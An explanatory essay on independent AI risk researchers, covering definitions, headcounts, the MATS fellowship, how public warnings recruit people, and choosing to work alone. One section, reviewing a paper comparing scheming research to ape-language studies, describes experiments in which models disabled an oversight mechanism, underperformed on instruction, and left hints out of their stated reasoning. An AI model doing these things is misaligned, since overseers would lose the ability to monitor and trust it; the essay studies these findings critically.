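# Independent Research on AI Risk and the Public Debate That Prompts It

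## Who studies AI risk outside universities and AI companies

Independent researchers on AI risk study the possible harms of artificial intelligence without being employed to do so by a university, AI company or established research organisation. They live on savings, another job or a small grant, and mostly publish on web forums and preprint servers (public archives for papers that no journal has reviewed yet). Some took up the subject after encountering it in public debate, through open letters, books, news, videos and widely read posts.

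The wider field is called AI safety, and researchers disagree about what it includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start with the simplest account, that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about the field in ways that do not fit this account. In a 2022 forum post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese defined AI safety more narrowly, as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). His definition excludes nearer problems such as biased algorithms or the safety of self-driving cars. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. The non-technical side consists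 of policy, governance and advocacy.

### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher chooses their own question and is not employed by a university, AI company or established research organisation to do the work. Both conditions apply to a particular project rather than a person's whole career, which makes most borderline cases easy to classify.

A doctoral student in machine learning is a university researcher while she works on her thesis, but she is an independent researcher at weekends if she spends them on a separate question that her supervisor neither set nor pays for. Her status is less clear if she runs the experiments on the department's computers or if her supervisor is listed as an author, since the university has then supplied much of what people working alone lack.

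A mentored fellowship is a fixed-term programme that gives newcomers a supervisor, a stipend and money for computing. Fellows are not employees, but some work on a question their mentor picked, and even those who pick their own have most of the support of a junior research post. It makes sense to exclude fellows from the count of independent researchers during the programme, and to include those who continue on their own afterwards.

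Two friends who register a non-profit so that a funder can pay them are still independent, because they choose their own question and don't answer to an established organisation. The people they later hire to work on the founders' agenda are not independent. The label can quickly go out of date. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes Alex Altair as an independent researcher while also mentioning that he was vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which repeats his earlier head count, lists Dovetail Research as an organisation with five staff.

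A funder's employee who writes about AI in the evenings also meets the definition, because nobody pays her for that writing. She still has an interest to declare, since her employer may fund the people whose results she discusses. Her work during office hours may not meet the definition, because some funders do their own research. McAleese counts 15 research staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of the field.

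The definition of independent research is weakest for an engineer at an AI company who has a private project. She may choose the question and do the work unpaid, but still need permission to publish. Transformer reports that from around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish and post online, and a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. If the company can block publication, it is misleading to call the work "independent", even if she did it unpaid.

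### Independent of an institution, or of the company under test

In news about the testing of AI models, "independent" usually means independent of the company whose model is being tested. Third-party evaluators do this testing. They include Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that exists to evaluate the most capable models. McAleese puts METR's staff at 31 and Apollo's at 19. A METR employee is independent of OpenAI but is not an independent researcher, because she has a salary, colleagues and an institution's agenda.

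A researcher with no employer can also depend on an AI company. Someone working at home on free credits from the company whose model he is studying has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Evaluators' independence from the companies is also a matter of degree. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Evaluators also need the companies' cooperation to get access to their systems. To judge how independent a study is, a reader therefore needs to know both who employed the researchers and how they depended on the company.

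### How the field grew up outside universities

Independent work has a larger place in AI safety than in most sciences, partly because the field did not begin in universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and modern work on alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values, grew from his writing. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit their decision to join the field to his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction, both of which anyone could read.

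A few academics took up the subject. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Most of their colleagues stayed away, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says academics saw the field as "very fringe" until quite recently.

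By the time universities became receptive to it, the research had become expensive. DeepMind and OpenAI could offer better computing resources than a university department, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to run AI. But the companies had also begun to sell products and to control what their researchers published. People who wanted to avoid both the constraints of companies and the slow pace of universities went to non-profits, most of them young. McAleese dates Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center to 2021, and METR and Apollo Research to 2023. Donors fund most of this work, and many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. McAleese's tables list MIRI as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and, from the same year, as an advocacy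 group with five staff.

People who study AI risk without an employer meet online. LessWrong is a forum for people interested in rationality, and many alignment researchers now post results there first. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the forum discusses AI risk, explains that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand. Readers then vote posts up or down. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot, with an admission rule that is unusual for a research venue. According to Transformer, members must first have won significant trust from existing members, which a newcomer can do by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment sufficient.

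Forums matter this much because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the field with the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which has long dealt with injustice and other tangible harms. For ethics, they used 1,775 papers from the proceedings of two conferences. Much of the newest safety research comes out as preprints and blog posts, so for safety they extended an earlier collection of reviewed work with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which brought the total to 1,780.

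MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best-known mentored fellowship. It places early-career researchers with established mentors for a few months; the summer 2026 round ran from June to August. Mentors have come from Anthropic, DeepMind and non-profits. One commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* recalled about six mentors and 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. Around the start of 2026 the programme had 446 alumni, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. The host donates to MATS and accepts its sponsorship, which is more reason to doubt his praise for it than the head count. MATS sorts researchers into "Connectors", who define new agendas and often start organisations, "Iterators", who develop an agenda through experiments, and "Amplifiers",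 who help teams grow.

### The field's culture as outsiders described it

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied the AI safety community from the outside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, April 2024). An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. For this ethnographic study, the researchers observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the study's timing was linked to the large sums the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting into the field in 2022. She wanted to see how a tight-knit community's ideas reached outsiders, some of whom had come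 only for the grants.

The authors found four mechanisms that keep the community going and enlarge it. A notice of a later talk by Ahmed, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), gives the same four:

- Online community-building, through career advice and web forums. This is where newcomers meet the ideas and learn which jobs and problems the community values.
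- AI forecasting, the practice of putting dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI.
- AI safety research itself, which turns the community's moral concerns into technical problems and proposed solutions.
- Prize competitions, in which a sponsor pays for the best answers to a question.

The mechanisms reinforce one another. Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, picks a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job at a technology company and reads the forums' research papers in her spare time. Evidence from inside the field also supports some of these links. Forecasts, for example, help shape MATS, a programme that trains researchers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS relies on forecasting sites for its view of when human-level AI will arrive,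 and that he used about 2033 as a central estimate for planning.

*Epistemic Norms* also reports that Ahmed and colleagues saw the community relying heavily on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. Altair's account of hiring supports the point about reputation. Independent researchers usually start out as strangers to potential employers, and he told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is far easier because he has to vet a stranger.

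The study is good evidence that these routes exist, but an ethnography of this kind describes practices and does not count recruits, so it is poor evidence of how many people take them. Its authors are also critics of the field. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors felt that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of powerful people in computing, though some of those reviewers had complained of overgeneralisation. That is a fair concern when a paper treats several overlapping groups as a single community, and reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to press it.

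### How many people work on AI risk

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (each is the work of one person employed full time). Roughly 600 are in technical safety, at 67 active organisations, and 500 are in non-technical work, at 49 organisations. In 2022 the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents. McAleese listed the organisations and their founding dates in a spreadsheet. He estimated each one's staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then making what he calls "an intuitive guess". He fitted curves to the data and found that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%.

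The totals are less precise than they look. The count for Google DeepMind is 30, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40 people. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision and suggested that the present total might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese attributed part of the change to his method, which assigned each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers as early as 2010, and McAleese conceded that his figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. Inflated early figures also make the fitted growth rate too low.

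People who work alone hardly appear in a list of organisations. Five of the technical rows have one person and five have two, which makes 15 FTEs, or about 2.5% of the total. Not all of these are independent, since the single-person rows include ARIA, a British government agency, and Roman Yampolskiy, a university professor.

The 2022 count came closer to measuring the number of independent researchers. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in roughly the previous six months. He put the people who belonged to none of his listed organisations in a row called "Other", which held about 80 people, more than a quarter of his technical total. The row also included academics and people in programmes such as MATS, so the number of independents must have been lower. That year, a commenter went through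 eight of the forum's leading authors and could identify only one, Neel Nanda, as independent. Six belonged to organisations, and he did not know whether the eighth did.

The 2022 data support little more than an estimate of some dozens of full-time independent researchers on the Alignment Forum. This estimate excludes people who published elsewhere and, because McAleese set out to count full-time work, those who studied the subject only part-time. Neither of his counts has a separate figure for independents. A July 2026 forum thread on the old total, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, still referred readers to the 2025 numbers. If technical staff kept growing at the fitted rate of 21%, there would be about 730 by late 2026, but that figure is extrapolated from guesses.

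### What independents do

A researcher working alone can spend a year on a question that larger groups have passed over, without first persuading a research director. Transformer complains that research in the field concentrates on too few topics, and the smallest entries in McAleese's tables suggest who works on others. Steven Byrnes, listed by himself, is the only entry under "brain-like AGI safety" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Formation Research, with two people, is the only entry under the risk of "lock-in". Some topics, though, are neglected for good reasons.

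Others check claims, as readers did on a small scale in the comments under McAleese's posts. One reader of the 2025 count noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and McAleese removed the duplicate. In 2022 a reader went through the non-technical list and argued that the total should be about 55, not 93. McAleese re-estimated several organisations as a result, cutting Epoch from ten people to four and dropping two others that seemed to have no full-time researchers. Readers could find these errors by looking at the organisations' team pages. Checking an experiment takes more work, because the checker may have to run it again.

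A third role is monitoring AI companies. AI Lab Watch, started in 2024, is the only organisation McAleese classes as a watchdog, and it has one staff member. Much of this work consists of comparing what companies publish with what they promised, which requires little computing power.

For many people, an independent project is also preparation for a job. MATS in practice expects applicants to have some tangible research output already, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and newcomers still find the field hard to enter although many organisations are hiring. That is a strong reason to do a first study alone. Work done mainly to learn research skills is called upskilling. It can succeed without finding anything new, for example when someone repeats a known experiment and learns to run the next one properly. Funders of such projects are paying for training and should judge them by what the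 researcher can do at the end.

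## How public debate brings people in and steers what they study

A plausible path from public debate to a research project has four steps. A person comes across a public warning, accepts that the stakes are high, looks for something to do about it, and takes up what the field's courses, forums and fellowships offer. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from organisations that train or recruit researchers. These organisations can count applicants and survey respondents, but they know much less about why those people came, and nothing about readers who found a warning convincing but didn't act on it.

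### Meeting a warning and believing it

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI when he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. Sherman now leads the AI Risk Network and runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public. The article changed his career, but he chose work that used his existing skills. A programmer who read it might have turned to research instead, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

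A survey from early 2021 gives a hint about larger numbers of people. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked anyone interested in AI safety what they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post about the answers, the survey's organiser guessed from the timing of responses that about half the respondents had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Even if the guess is right, these people may have first heard about AI risk somewhere other than where they heard about the survey, and regular viewers of Miles's channel already had some interest in the subject. It would be better to ask people directly what changed their minds. Another commenter had done this with 70 people, in a survey summed up as "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately.

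The post also summarises two sources on whether machine-learning researchers accept that the stakes are high. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, researchers who had thought more about human-level machine intelligence considered a catastrophe more likely and more often wanted society to invest in safety research. Thinking about the subject may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Researchers with five years' experience or less were also more concerned than more experienced ones. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. So shortly before AI became front-page news, many of the people best equipped to do the work had not come across the argument, at least under that name.

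### Do warnings of extinction move the public?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers unconnected with their own lives. In polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but the same public ranks AI low among the problems facing society. For most people, accepting that the danger is real does not lead to action.

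Search data support the same conclusion. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and the government summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides involving chatbots.

The paper's own experiment surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.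 Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

This method ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still move some people. Picking a message in a survey is much easier than acting on it. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can pull the average down a lot, as happened with mental health. The researchers want the public to press for regulation, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier polling they rely on.

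Trippenbach and colleagues studied mass political action, which is the main limit on applying their findings to how people enter research. A research field needs very few people, so a warning can fail with the public and still recruit researchers. If 11 million people read a warning and only one in 10,000 of them takes up the subject full time, that is 1,100 people, enough to double the field by McAleese's count. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing safety community to act, and they suggest that its members are unusual in this respect. Existential risk also did somewhat better among respondents aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of the six themes, and newcomers to AI safety research are often students.

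### Looking for something to do

When asked in the 2021 survey what would help them, people in industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways of proving their ability to employers. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews and ideas for projects. In *AI safety career bottlenecks survey responses responses*, the organiser replied to individual requests, including ones for a list of resources and for a chance to work with someone more experienced. The organiser later recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for existing help that they hadn't heard of.

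A later survey asked 61 people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, what they planned to do next. The vast majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and many planned further reading or a degree. Only two said they would seek funding, so presumably hardly any planned to work alone and live on a grant.

MATS lists self-directed projects among the ways to prepare an application, along with research programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS and technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good. Fellows often come from independent work. In a review of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have done without MATS. More than a third said they would have done alignment research anyway, 24% on their own (the most common answer) and 13% with a mentor.

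### What the application figures show

Applications to MATS are the best available measure of how many people want to enter the field. Transformer reports that they rose roughly twentyfold over three years, but gives no source or starting count. MATS (2026), a May 2026 set of analyses of the programme's selection process, has more detailed figures. It lists no author or publisher, but MATS staff probably wrote it, since it uses internal application records and includes advice on designing the next round. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 of them, roughly 5%, received offers. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, according to Rocket and colleagues.

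MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications for the five most recent of these cohorts:

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The MATS applicant pool grew about fivefold in two and a half years, from 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 to the summer of 2026. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post whose author helped MATS grow, estimates that applications grew 1.8 times a year, or nearly sixfold over three years. Transformer's figure of a twentyfold rise over three years would require growth of about 2.7 times a year. It could still be right if the three years began in 2022, when MATS was tiny, or if it included unfinished applications. In either case, the figure mostly reflects a new programme becoming known.

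Application totals also overstate how fast interest in the field is growing, because some rejected applicants reapply. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* counts 569 returning applicants and 1,638 first-timers in the summer 2026 round, so about a quarter had applied before.

The figures are of little use for testing the effect of particular warnings. The table begins a year after the 2023 extinction statement. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, in September 2025, between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 cohorts. Applications rose by 52% between those two summers, compared with 23% the year before. The book may have contributed, but summer 2026 was also the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of within each mentor's group, or "stream", which may have affected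 how many people applied. MATS had already analysed that round when the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, so the letter can't have affected the figures.

The applicants' education is some evidence against a large influx from the general public. Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. If popular books and videos were bringing in many people without research training, the opposite should have happened. The commentary beside the table describes that opposite trend, which contradicts the table's numbers. The table gives a doctoral share of only 8% for summer 2026, but the percentages for that round add up to 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing and the drop is probably not real.

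### ChatGPT, money and jobs

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed within about six months. Someone who took up AI safety in 2023 may have done so because of a warning, because they had used ChatGPT, or because ChatGPT made an old warning believable, and annual counts can't separate these causes.

Counts of researchers can at most show that growth sped up. In 2022 McAleese's growth model predicted 484 full-time equivalents in technical safety by 2025, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 620. ChatGPT, the warnings, the money that followed and his upward revision of the earlier data could all have contributed to the difference. He also found that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar had risen from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves,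 so some of the increase will be people relabeling work they already did.

Funding also increased. Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has alone put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups and individual researchers working on the transition to transformative AI. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia was not short of students. Students may choose the subject because it is popular and offers grants and jobs, without having read any warnings about AI.

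Surveys of MATS alumni suggest that career motives matter but don't explain everything. In an opt-in MATS survey from 2025 with 123 respondents, 30 named a stronger résumé as a way the programme had helped, almost as many as the 32 who named research or technical skill. Yet 35% of the alumni surveyed for Rocket and colleagues' review said they would have taken part without a stipend. That is evidence against money being the main attraction, although the survey leaves out people who stayed away because the stipend was too low. Some of those who would have taken part unpaid had savings or a job to go back to.

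### Who picks the topic

The motive that brings someone to work on AI risk can affect which topic they choose, how they word the question and how they read an ambiguous result. Mentors and funders seem to influence the choice of topic more than public debate does, at least for people in fellowships.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, and its "mechanistic" branch tries to trace the individual computations. It was the subject of 52% of the presentations MATS fellows gave in the winter of 2023–24. Public warnings probably don't explain such a large share. The 2023 statement, for example, is a single sentence about the risk of extinction and doesn't mention any research method.

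The way MATS fills its places is a better explanation. The programme chooses its mentors first, then selects fellows to suit them. According to Rocket and colleagues, the number of fellows depends on how much money MATS raises, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, took 30 people into a training phase and kept ten, out of a cohort of 63. The review acknowledged that a programme with about 60 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field. MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant in later rounds.

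Fellows do have some choice. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. But they could rank only the streams on offer, so an applicant with an idea that no mentor shares has to drop it or work on it elsewhere.

Critics of the interpretability boom also blame funders and institutions. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why everyone wanted to join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers who study language processing complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream academic venues and kept rediscovering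 existing methods. These critics all have their own research programmes to defend, and none of them measured what drew the newcomers. MATS's account of its own selection is stronger evidence because it describes how money and mentors determine the mix of topics. Institutional fashions can also end suddenly, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

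Someone working alone has no mentor to satisfy, so public debate may have more influence on what they study. They may just as easily copy the topics that fellowships reward, hoping to get into one. The MATS figures don't show which is more common, because they cover only people who applied to a programme.

Fellowships also select for motive. On the 2026 MATS application form, applicants ranked the risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. This may be because stronger applicants know the field's usual answer better, and the link was weaker among applicants who reached the last stage. Still, the people who get in are more likely than other applicants to agree with the programme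 about which dangers matter most.

### How concern can affect the wording and the reading

Shared beliefs matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

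Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, though she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to teach a chimpanzee called Nim, documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing the answers they wanted. In his most famous sentence, Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. The data fitted a much simpler explanation, that Nim kept making signs until somebody gave him what he wanted. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the research.

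Summerfield and colleagues blame this failure on excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers' strong interest in one answer, reliance on anecdotes without proper comparisons, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in the work on scheming, and note that the media have picked up that work, "often in lurid terms". A newcomer who learns about it from the news is therefore likely to start with a loaded version of the question.

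Some of the experiments they review show how much the wording matters. In one, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve this at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something else. Some models took steps such as disabling an oversight mechanism, which the researchers called "in-context scheming". The experiment could equally be described as testing which of two conflicting goals a model follows when its instructions heavily emphasize one of them. That description would leave readers much less alarmed about models in ordinary use.

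Summerfield and colleagues separate capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do without being told to. In an early study of "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might give away dangerous information. The model did so, and answered correctly under different instructions. This showed that it could underperform on request, but left open whether a model would do so for reasons of its own, which is what people worried about scheming want to know.

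Even with a neutral question, the result may have more than one interpretation. In another experiment, researchers added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Models often switched to the suggested answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Some people saw the omission as a sign of deception, but the written reasoning may just be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. People who already expect models to deceive will find the first interpretation more natural, so researchers have reason to decide before the experiment what each outcome would mean.

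In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues argue that most safety researchers are worried about powerful AI and may therefore over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. They add that a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to have found such behaviour. The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison with apes does not show that worried researchers misread results more often than others do. A direct test would be to give worried and unworried readers the same transcripts and compare their judgements.

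The comparison also has limits. Some scheming studies, including the sandbagging experiment, did have control conditions. AI models are also easier to check than chimpanzees because other researchers can often run the same prompt hundreds of times. The paper covers experiments published by mid-2025, so its criticisms may not apply to later work or later models. It also accepts that scheming is possible in principle, since badly specified rewards can give a system unwanted goals and its training text contains many human schemes it could copy.

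Terrace wanted the project to succeed as much as anyone, and had hoped to take Nim to the African jungle one day as an interpreter. He still found the error, and changed his mind after many hours of watching the videotapes and going through the counts.

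## Deciding whether to work without an institution

A person who wants to study AI risk can work alone, at a university, in an AI company, at a non-profit or in a mentored fellowship. Many researchers pass through several of these. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) said he had done independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year and planned to do AI safety research full time for the next six months. He later co-founded Apollo Research. For most people the decision is about the next few months, and they can reverse it, though sometimes that means giving up a lot.

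### What each setting offers

The table gives the usual pattern, to which there are many exceptions.

| Setting | Choice of question | Speed | Supervision | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Open, within what savings or a funder will cover | Quick to start, often slow to finish | None unless the researcher finds it | Savings, another job or short grants | Full |
| University | Limited by the supervisor at first, wider later | Slow | A supervisor, for students | Stipend or salary | Wide |
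| AI company | The employer's priorities | Fast, with the most computing power | Managers and colleagues | Usually the highest | The company may need to approve |
| Non-profit | The organisation's agenda | Varies | Managers and colleagues | Salary, dependent on donors | Usually wide, though evaluators may have agreements with the companies they test |
| Mentored fellowship | The streams on offer | A few months, with a fixed end | A mentor | Stipend and computing money | Usually wide |

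The main attraction of working alone is the freedom to choose the question, which matters most when the answer might embarrass an employer. Researchers who expect the kind of review that the former OpenAI employee described to Transformer have a reason to avoid such projects, so a company can influence what its staff study without blocking a paper. An independent researcher avoids this pressure, but one who lives on grants still has to choose questions that a funder will support.

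Someone working alone can start on a question immediately and post the result as soon as it is finished. The work itself tends to be slower, because nobody shares the routine coding or points out mistakes. Neither independent researchers nor universities can afford to train a leading model, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Transformer.

Pay differs in certainty as well as amount. An employee has a contract, while an independent researcher may have to apply for money again every few months. A doctoral student with a mediocre thesis still gets a degree that employers recognise. An independent researcher gets no certificate ("you basically have to make the certificate yourself," as Hobbhahn puts it), and a year of unsuccessful work may look like a gap in a career.

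### Hobbhahn's paradox

Hobbhahn noticed that there seem to be few people for whom independent research makes sense. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Good independent research requires the ability to set an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline and some way of evaluating and correcting one's own work.
2. Most people have to learn these skills. In a doctoral programme or a company research team, mentors make sure that they do, but working alone provides no such guarantee.
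3. Existing institutions often want to hire people who already have the skills.
4. People who lack the skills will probably do poor or inefficient research on their own, unless they have a mentor or are especially talented.

It seems to follow that anyone able to do good work alone could have a job instead, and that anyone who can't get a job would do the work badly. Hobbhahn thinks this conclusion is too quick, and lists five situations in which independent research is a plausible choice:

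- **A side project or a transition.** Master's and doctoral students already have some research skills, and can apply them to AI safety when their main work is on something else. Hobbhahn considers this the most obvious case for a project of less than a year.
- **An agenda that no group is pursuing.** A researcher may be able to persuade a funder that a topic is worthwhile even though no existing organisation gives it priority. Hobbhahn's examples are John Wentworth and Neel Nanda. He adds that such people should aim to become mentors sooner or later, since an agenda worth funding is probably worth more than one person's time.
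- **No wish for a full-time job.** Family or other commitments may leave room for some research but not for a normal post.
- **Too few jobs.** Good candidates may outnumber vacancies, and independent work can prepare them for the next opening.
- **A preference for independence.** Some people want to live in a particular place, keep flexible hours or have complete freedom in their research.

Steven Byrnes, whose one-person agenda on brain-like AI appears in McAleese's count, is an example of the last situation. In a comment on the post, he said he became independent because he didn't want to move to another city and few organisations that might have hired him accepted remote workers.

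Most of these situations show why a skilled person might not take a job, but they don't weaken the premise that people without research skills will do poor research. The shortage of jobs is the hardest case for applicants to judge, because a capable person who loses out to slightly stronger candidates may receive the same rejection letter as someone who isn't ready. Only the capable person has good grounds for carrying on alone. Hobbhahn worried that independent research would become the default whenever organisations lacked room, and that people would leave the field after a bad experience.

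The paradox also assumes that the aim is a new finding. If the aim is to build skills, a weak result matters much less. Hobbhahn says that people who ask him about independent research often realise during the conversation that they would rather understand and replicate existing work. A commenter called Jozdien set out to produce something original, but he lacked the background to know what would be new, became discouraged and put off trying again for a long time. He thought the attempt had taught him a lot, but recommended that newcomers expect to spend a while learning first.

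People who work alone to get hired should also check that the work resembles the job. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who was looking to hire generalists, doubted the common advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to be hired for. A well-run experiment shows this for a research job, but it is little evidence that someone can manage an office or a budget.

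### Can newcomers do without supervision?

In 2021, John Wentworth argued for working independently. He was 29, chose his own research agenda and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he got a decision about a month later. He published most of his work on LessWrong.

His argument depends on his view that alignment researchers lack both answers and an agreed way of framing the problems. Such a field needs people with new approaches, but a junior employee who joins an established group will usually adopt the group's approach. An independent researcher has no such commitment, but must explain a great deal, because readers don't share the researcher's assumptions and may not see why the question matters.

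Wentworth was writing for people with a broad technical background, probably at graduate level, and didn't recommend this path to everyone. He had never been to graduate school himself. He thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how their work would address them. His test was to ask what the most important problems in the field are and how one plans to solve them. He left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, after trying several other things. He guessed that someone with his background and a clear goal from the start could have gotten a grant in a few months.

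Sceptics reply that most newcomers can't answer those questions without help. Judgement about which problems are promising takes years to develop, usually by working with someone who already has it. A supervisor can tell a student after a week that an approach failed five years ago, while someone working alone may need three months to find out. Few other fields expect beginners to direct themselves. Some sceptics worry more about the longer term, because researchers who never work under an experienced person may not become good supervisors, whom the field also needs.

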